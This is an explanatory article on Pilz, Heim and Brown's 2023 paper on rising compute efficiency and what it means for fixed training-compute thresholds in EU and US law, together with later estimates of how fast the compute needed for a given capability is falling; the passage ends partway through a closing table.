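# Pilz, Heim and Brown on compute efficiency and fixed compute thresholds

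## Training compute, legal thresholds and the 2023 paper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, examines the falling cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance. This cost falls each year, partly because a dollar buys more computation and partly because better methods need less of it. The paper analyses who benefits and what this means for governments that want to control dangerous AI capabilities.

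The argument bears on a kind of law that barely existed when the paper came out. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used fixed amounts of training compute to identify AI models that deserve special oversight. If developers can later build an equally capable model with a fraction of the compute, that model can fall below the threshold. This conclusion follows fairly directly from the paper's model of compute efficiency, but other works state it more explicitly.

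### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a fractional part.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would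 need roughly a year to reach 10^25 operations, the figure in EU law, and ten thousand would need the same time to reach 10^26, the American figure. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Estimates of a model's training compute can count different stages of its development. Most cover only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns from a broad range of data. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out the later stages. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that so many downstream developers fine-tune the same model that measuring compute again each time would be a heavy burden for little gain.

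### Why lawmakers chose it

The case for using compute in law starts with scaling laws, the relationships researchers have measured between a model's training compute and its loss, or prediction error. As compute increases, along with data and parameters, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm.

A regulator can also have the figure early. Large training runs tie up tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them closely, and they can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. For a language model the common rule of thumb is:

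training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. A developer can calculate these figures before training, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities can be tested.

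A cloud company that rents out chips can also confirm a developer's compute figure without seeing the model's design or data, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. Compute is also not easy to game. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without losing the underlying capability. At a rental price they describe as optimistic, they estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These costs keep university groups and most small companies well below both thresholds.

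The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Some models trained with a great deal of compute will be harmless, and some small specialised ones could be dangerous. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to identify models for further scrutiny, with tests of the model itself then determining which precautions its developer must take. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

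### The thresholds and their status in December 2026

The EU has the lowest of the general compute thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and puts some of them in a special class for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

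According to Heim and Koessler, a provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Because the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, the provider may try to show that its model poses none. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold.

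For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission had no power to enforce any of this. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold has not changed, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists 10^25 as in force in September 2026. It does not adjust automatically, but the European Commission's *Article 51* includes a duty on the Commission to amend the thresholds as technology evolves. The legislators anticipated the problem, naming "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of what might call for an amendment.

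President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, introduced the first compute thresholds. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the later European one, and a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies above either threshold had to tell the US federal government about current or planned training runs, report how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025, which ended the federal thresholds.

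State laws in California and New York still use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold, but its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

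The heaviest duties in both states depend on a company's revenue as well as the model's compute, while compute alone triggers the EU's presumption.

### The paper and what it claims about regulation

When the paper appeared, Pilz was at Georgetown University, Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and Brown was an independent researcher. They posted the first version in November 2023, the month after Biden's order and before the EU had adopted its Act, and a revised one in February 2024. On 11 April 2025 they published a nine-page version under the same title in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). They left the equations out of this version and referred readers to the longer one for them.

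Pilz, Heim and Brown took much of their framework from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. Tucker and colleagues studied what happens when developers need less data to reach a given performance. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to compute, including its two central effects (cheaper access for everyone, and better performance for every budget). They credit the earlier paper as having "first introduced many of the ideas" in their own.

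Pilz, Heim and Brown open with the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Training a model to classify 93% of the images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 99%. They also cite OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

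These figures are in dollars, while legal thresholds are set in operations. Part of the saving came from cheaper computation, which doesn't change the number of operations, and the rest came from methods that need fewer of them. The ImageNet figure shows how quickly the cost of repeating a known result can fall, but the compute required fell by less than 200-fold.

The paper makes two claims about regulation that have different implications, and one is pessimistic. As more actors become able to reproduce a dangerous model with less and less compute, Pilz and colleagues write, "it becomes increasingly challenging to regulate the creation of such models". At first only a handful of companies can produce a dangerous capability, but smaller firms and eventually individuals become able to do so too, and no regulator can watch all of them.

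The paper also argues that the developers who spend most on compute will generally have the most capable models, so they will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments that monitor those few developers can require them to test for such capabilities and give warning, which gives time to prepare defences. Heim and Pilz qualify this in their summary of the paper, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, where they write that regulating large-scale compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

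Both claims can be true, because the first is about capabilities that have existed for a while and the second is about new ones. Pilz and colleagues state two assumptions behind the hopeful claim, that the worst risks come from the most capable models and that those models are the ones trained with the most compute. They give a possible exception to the second assumption. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and they think similar tools could play a part in developing biological weapons. They also concede that oversight of compute may be inadequate if AI ever enables individuals to cause large-scale harm.

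The paper does not analyze any legal threshold. It mentions the figure 10^25 only in a remark that GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed that amount. The thresholds it discusses are performance thresholds, the levels of performance at which a model becomes able to do something new. Its category of "large compute investors" is relative, covering whoever spends most at the time, whereas a statute that uses 10^25 sets a fixed amount. Advice to watch the biggest spenders can therefore stay sound for years while any particular number becomes outdated. Readers who cite the paper against fixed thresholds are adding a short inference of their own.

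Heim took that step himself the following year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written with Leonie Koessler. They cite the 2023 paper for the point that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and add that this may weaken the link between a specific threshold and the level of risk it represents. They expected the change to be gradual and still considered compute thresholds the best initial filter available, provided that regulators keep them up to date.

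## The model and what it implies for a fixed threshold

The step from falling training costs to a weakening legal threshold needs only two functions, one for hardware and one for algorithms.

### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to a trained model in two. A developer invests i dollars in compute and gets a budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h is hardware price performance. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, for example, f_h turns $7 million into 10^25 operations. Training then turns the operations into a model with performance p:

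p = f_a(b)

Here f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Pilz and colleagues keep it apart from capability, which is a task the model can do in the real world, such as solving a coding problem. They also assume that the developer has enough data. Putting one function inside the other gives compute efficiency, f_c:

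p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both f_h and f_a rise over time. For any budget b and year t, f_a(b, t+1) > f_a(b, t), and the same holds for f_h at any investment. So f_c rises too, and the same investment buys a better model each year.

An improvement in compute efficiency shifts the whole curve on a graph of performance against investment. The curve moves up because a given investment yields higher performance (the performance effect), and left because a given level of performance requires less investment (the access effect). Both effects describe the same shift, but they can differ greatly in size. Where the curve is nearly flat, a follower may save most of the cost of reaching a given performance while the leader gains almost no performance.

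Tucker and colleagues gave a short proof of both effects in their 2020 paper on data efficiency, and it also applies to compute. Suppose better methods make b operations worth g(b) of the old ones, where g(b) is larger than b. Performance f rises with compute, so f(g(b)) is higher than f(b), which is the performance effect. If g is continuous, some budget smaller than b is worth b of the old operations and so reaches the old performance, which is the access effect.

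In the simplest case, g multiplies every budget by the same number, as a phrase like "3× a year" implies. Later measurements suggest that small and large budgets may not gain equally.

### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, have sizeable budgets but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

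The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose that the large investor has $100 million, the secondary actor has $10 million and a small research group has $1 million, and that compute efficiency rises tenfold at each step. At t = 0, X costs $1 billion and none of them can afford it. The large investor gets it at t = 1, when it costs $100 million. The secondary actor gets it at t = 2 for $10 million, and the research group at t = 3 for $1 million.

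The large investor is still spending $100 million at t = 3, which now buys what would have cost $10 billion at t = 1. The improvements that let the small group reach X also let the large investor do more with the same budget. In Heim and Pilz's version of the example, the leading developer already has a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the second developer reaches X.

Until the second developer reaches X, the leader is the only one that has it. Pilz and colleagues discuss this under the heading "threshold effects" (unrelated to legal thresholds). They mean that a small increase in compute sometimes brings a large gain in capability, as when language models become able to add three-digit numbers. Most of these gains are rapid rather than instantaneous, but they can still give the leader a temporary monopoly, because a slight improvement can turn a model that can't quite write coherent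 sentences into a usable chatbot.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that efficiency improvements benefit everyone equally, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues know that all three assumptions are false.

Spending has grown, mostly among the leaders. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million to train in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. This growth widens the leaders' advantage beyond what efficiency alone would give them, though Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to sustain exponential growth in spending only for a limited time.

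Unequal access to improvements also favours the leaders. They can hire many of the best researchers, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders. A method that stays inside one company doesn't lower anyone else's costs, so secrecy slows the access effect until staff change jobs, details leak or someone else has the same idea.

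The assumption about self-trained models matters most for the spread of dangerous capabilities, and when it fails, the followers are mostly the ones who benefit. A developer can sell access to a model over the internet and still block misuse. If it publishes the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone with enough hardware to run the model has its capabilities at once, and the developer cannot take them back. Theft of the parameters has much the same effect. In these cases the recipient gets the capability without a training run large enough to cross a training compute threshold.

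### Performance ceilings and competition

The leader's advantage also depends on whether further improvement is still useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands gets no more useful when its model improves on rare words. The performance effect fades near such a ceiling while the access effect continues, so followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that rapidly diminishing returns could also let followers catch up, even without a visible ceiling.

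Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take this much further. They compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a developer who spends $1,000 every time. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware that improves 1.4-fold. Loss follows a standard scaling law:

L = A × C^(−α) + L_0

C is compute adjusted for better algorithms, A and α are constants, and L_0 is the error that no amount of compute removes. Both developers' errors approach L_0, so the gap between them widens, peaks and then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing exponentially. With the main parameters, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two developers start level. With an older estimate of α, it peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds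 for models that learn from synthetic or adaptively chosen data instead of a fixed body of human text.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in a follow-up from the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On measures without one, it generally persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than log log C). The same ability can be measured both ways. As Tucker and colleagues had pointed out, a system that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability gains less than one percentage point, but the number of tasks it can expect to complete before its first error rises from 99 to 999.

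This distinction matters for dangerous capabilities. If the harm comes from reaching a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, developers with small budgets may eventually get there, and the leaders' further progress does little to reduce that harm. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or the speed of an attack, may have no such limit, so the leaders' advantage could last in those areas. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that convergence may take a long time, with the leaders pulling further ahead first.

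In business, a leader can keep its position after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects and give the example of Google, which built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software, making it hard for customers to switch. In zero-sum competition, where one side gains only by beating another, even a tiny advantage can bring most of the reward, as when a slightly faster trading algorithm gets to the profitable trade first. Neither effect does much to stop the spread of a dangerous capability, because a company can dominate a market while others train models that are just as dangerous.

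### Applying the model to a legal threshold

A legal threshold is easy to add to these equations, but the result extends the model and is not one of Pilz and colleagues' findings.

A statute sets a fixed threshold of b* operations. The best model that anyone can train without crossing this threshold has performance f_a(b*, t), which rises every year. The smallest compute budget that reaches Capability X in year t, b_X(t), falls as algorithms improve. Once it is below b*, a developer can train a model with Capability X without crossing the threshold. Better hardware also reduces the price of b* operations, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold.

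Only algorithmic efficiency changes how capable a model trained with a given number of operations is. Cheaper hardware changes who can pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but not the capability of the resulting model. Heim and Koessler draw this distinction and suggest that the EU's AI Act "might reflect a misunderstanding" where it lists hardware efficiency beside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold.

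Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. This is the bottom of the range of estimates, 3× to 60×, that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start then needs

b_X(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

and it passes below 10^25 when 3^t = 10, after about 2.1 years. The table adds costs, using Heim and Koessler's starting prices and the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

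| Year | Compute needed for X (FLOP) | Cost of training X | Cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $70 million | $7.0 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $17 million | $5.0 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4.0 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $0.94 million | $2.6 million |

By the third year, a developer can train X for under $1 million and stay well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with exactly that much compute would by then match one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. If efficiency improved 60× a year, the compute needed to train X would fall below the threshold in less than seven months.

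The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Barnett, who considers a ban on training above a threshold, concludes that governments must lower it once dangerous models can be trained below it. In the example, keeping pace with algorithmic progress would mean lowering a threshold of 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 within three years. Because hardware would also have become cheaper, a training run at the new threshold would cost about $94,000 instead of $7 million. The rule would then cover many start-ups and university groups as well as the handful of rich companies it was written for.

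Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma, and they don't think the threshold should automatically fall as algorithms improve. They treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. Society may get better at coping with a given capability, for instance if AI helps defenders more than attackers, and regulators may learn that some of the models they worried about are harmless. Either would be a reason to lower the threshold more slowly, or even to raise it. Barnett is less optimistic and points out that if algorithmic progress continues, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would probably make it infeasible to govern AI through compute.

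### Why the line still catches the leaders

The leading developers' training compute, f_h(i), grows as hardware improves even if they spend the same amount, and faster if they spend more. A company that has passed 10^25 FLOP will therefore stay above that threshold unless it chooses to train with less compute and gives up performance it could have had.

A fixed threshold can therefore still identify the developers most likely to discover new dangerous capabilities, long after it no longer covers everyone who can reproduce the old ones. Heim and Koessler think models beyond the current frontier are the most important to cover, because their capabilities are the hardest to predict.

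A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models besides the leaders'. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, extrapolated from models released between 2017 and 2023 and forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They compared this with a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A moving threshold would be much easier to administer, but because it rises with the frontier, it would release older capabilities from oversight even sooner than a fixed one, even though the training of a larger model doesn't make those capabilities safer.

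### Using the critical period

Compute rules may influence when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it does, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from the 2023 paper. Much of Pilz and colleagues' advice is therefore about the critical period, the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors.

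Pilz, Heim and Brown call for tests for dangerous capabilities and warnings to governments, and they want large compute investors to assess wider risks. Heim and Pilz add good information security, since theft would end the critical period early. Testing matters because costs fall whether or not anyone has noticed the danger. If a developer overlooks a capability for a year, others lose a year in which they could have prepared. In their conclusion, Pilz and colleagues count the critical period from disclosure instead of discovery, which explains their otherwise odd claim that sharing information can extend it.

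Governments could use the time to control the other things an attacker needs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could stop someone from making a pathogen even if an AI model has supplied the knowledge. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm.

The leaders' better models could also help with defence, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, where the models are about equally good, a leader may be able to run many more copies. But some defences need intrusive permissions, such as access to sensitive networks or private messages, and the advantage is smaller against a hostile state than against an individual. In some fields, attack may also be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure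 for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Finally, no one can rely on a leading model for defence if it is hard to control.

For capabilities of this kind, Pilz and colleagues recommend preparing restrictions before anyone knows whether they will be needed. They think developers should be slow to publish the parameters of advanced models and should give access to responsible researchers instead. Governments may need the power to impose moratoria on certain research. Leading developers could also agree to pause together, but this works only while few others can train the same models, and during a long pause the access effect would let more developers do so. Pilz and colleagues concede that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute might not fully control the spread of these capabilities.

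## Measurements of how fast compute requirements fall

In Pilz, Heim and Brown's formal model, the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, but they did not specify a rate. The rate determines how long a fixed threshold keeps covering that capability. Researchers have estimated it by comparing past models and, more recently, by training small models under controlled conditions. Their central estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

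### The rates known in 2023

Pilz and colleagues reported that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4× a year. Later figures are similar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5× a year over six decades, and Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses 1.3×.

Algorithmic progress lets a capable model fall below a compute threshold, but Pilz and colleagues had a good measurement of it only for image recognition. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a fall of about 2.5× a year. The figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which also showed that such numbers can depend heavily on the accuracy chosen. When Erdil and Besiroglu simply tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed score, it halved every 7.7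 months for 60% accuracy but every three weeks for 88%, which was close to the best then achieved. Laws about dangerous capabilities deal with the highest levels of performance, where there are the fewest models to compare.

### Estimates from past language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). As Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, summarises it, they used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or roughly 3× a year. They fitted a scaling law with two extra terms:

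L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and E the error that remains however large N and D become. q_N and q_D represent how well developers use parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. The study covers only pre-training, and only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it is best read as history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for its range of 2× to 6× a year.

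Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the equation's assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, data looks less useful than it is, and the fit overstates progress over time. If they use more data, the fit understates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

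Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstates progress. It estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so it could be nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons, such as the size of the models studied.

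Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

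The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The three families give separate estimates of 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues also excluded models they knew to be distilled (trained on a stronger model's outputs) and assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale.

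Both studies try to measure frontier progress, which is how much more developers get out of a given amount of compute as methods improve. Catch-up progress, the rate at which later developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, matters more for a legal threshold. It may be faster, because later developers know the capability is achievable and can learn from the leader's model.

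Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of several capability levels on an index of AI benchmarks, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average gave about 60×, a rate at which the compute needed halves every two months. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

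These lines are often based on only a handful of models. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both earlier studies, notes that one of Scher's slopes is 30,000× a year. A rate calculated from just two models can be even more extreme. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute requirements would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

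Ho lists other problems that affect nearly all of these estimates. Many developers keep their training compute secret. There is little public data on compute for the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a useful product, although much recent progress has come from this post-training. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than real ability, though Ho thinks this accounts for only a small part of the measured progress. Reasoning models can match models trained with about ten times as much compute on some benchmarks, but they cost more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

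Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho admits that this personal judgement might change from day to day. Ho is also troubled that a rate of 10× would imply a roughly million-fold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart but are not very different in design.

### Controlled experiments

The 2024 study implied that pre-training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removed or replaced its improvements one at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed each time to reach the same loss.

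Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. Together, the innovations they tested, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. With published estimates added for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total was still below 100×.

Their proposed explanation is scale-dependent innovation, a change in method whose efficiency gain grows with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that error, excluding the part no model can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. These curves imply that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows roughly as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. They estimated by extrapolation that at 1.3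 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, switching from LSTMs to an early form of Transformer would increase compute efficiency 352-fold.

The other scale-dependent innovation they identify was a better balance between parameters and data. A widely cited rule from 2020 recommended too little data for large models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with what became known as "Chinchilla scaling". The calculated gain from this correction was another 3.7× at the 2023 compute budget. Together, the two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360× total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total gain averages about 2.1× a year over the whole period.

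The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and the European threshold is nearly a thousand times larger than that budget. Even with the curves anchored to a measured result, the total gain could be from 485× to 35,860× if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The finding that the two innovations account for most of the gain is more robust than the estimate of its size.

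Historical rates can also be a poor guide to the future because they depend on the baseline. If researchers compare a series of ever larger modern Transformers with an LSTM, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, but if they compare the same series with an ordinary Transformer, the only gain is a one-off 2×. Developers already use Transformers, so a growing advantage over LSTMs would not by itself reduce the compute needed to reproduce a current model. Developers would need new methods or better data to reduce it.

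### Who gains when improvements depend on scale

Pilz, Heim and Brown made no claim about the slope of the performance curve, and their equations still hold if performance improves more at large compute budgets than at small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may amount to only a 20× gain, less than the 32× they expect from hardware. Developers at the frontier gained thousands-fold. The leaders' advantage is therefore larger than it would be if efficiency improved equally at all scales, and individuals benefit less from the access effect. Scale-dependent methods would favour the leaders even if they published everything.

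Scale dependence offers less protection against well-funded followers. A company trying to reproduce a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP might use 10^25, which would give it most of the benefit of a scale-dependent method. In the fitted curves, cutting compute by a factor of ten roughly halves the Transformer's advantage, whereas cutting it by a factor of a million reduces the advantage almost fiftyfold.

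Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that scale dependence could also make a fixed limit on training compute last longer, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute kept growing. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers, a one-time change. But 10^18 FLOP is far below any legal threshold, and Forethought notes that larger budgets may make new methods worthwhile. Future progress may therefore be faster or slower than past rates suggest.

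### Better data and distillation

Better data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, expert-written examples and synthetic data generated by other models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, better data improved compute efficiency by 12.0× and better model designs by 3.7×. Changing both together improved it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well short of the roughly 44× that multiplying the two gains would give. The experiment left out synthetic data and post-training, and it measured performance on fairly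 easy benchmarks.

These gains could be smaller for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has more to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same material many times. If the gains are smaller for large models, public datasets help small developers more than large ones, the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers. Private data favors large developers, since leading companies spend billions of dollars on material that others can't use.

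Distillation helps followers most. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute that trained the stronger model, so the follower appears far more efficient. Someone must still train the stronger model first, so distillation has a strong access effect but little performance effect. It lets followers move below a threshold faster than estimates of frontier progress suggest. A leader can limit this by restricting access to its model, but not after publishing the parameters.

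Several kinds of progress have reduced the cost of matching GPT-2. Byrnes compares the original training run in 2019, which cost about $43,000, with a recent one that cost $73, a fall of about 600× in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes 6× of this to cheaper hardware, 5× to better algorithms, 2.5× to software that makes better use of the chips, and 8× to better data. Only the better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40×, or about 1.7× a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Training time can also fall because chips spend less time idle, but this doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't affect a threshold set in operations.

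### Time to fall below a threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes 1 / log₁₀(r) years to fall tenfold. The table shows how long that requirement would take to fall from 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, to the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Where the rate comes from | Time to fall below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
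| 1.57× | Patel and Han, small experiments, 2019–2025 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction of 2012–2023 | 3.1 years |
| 3× | The 2024 study of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
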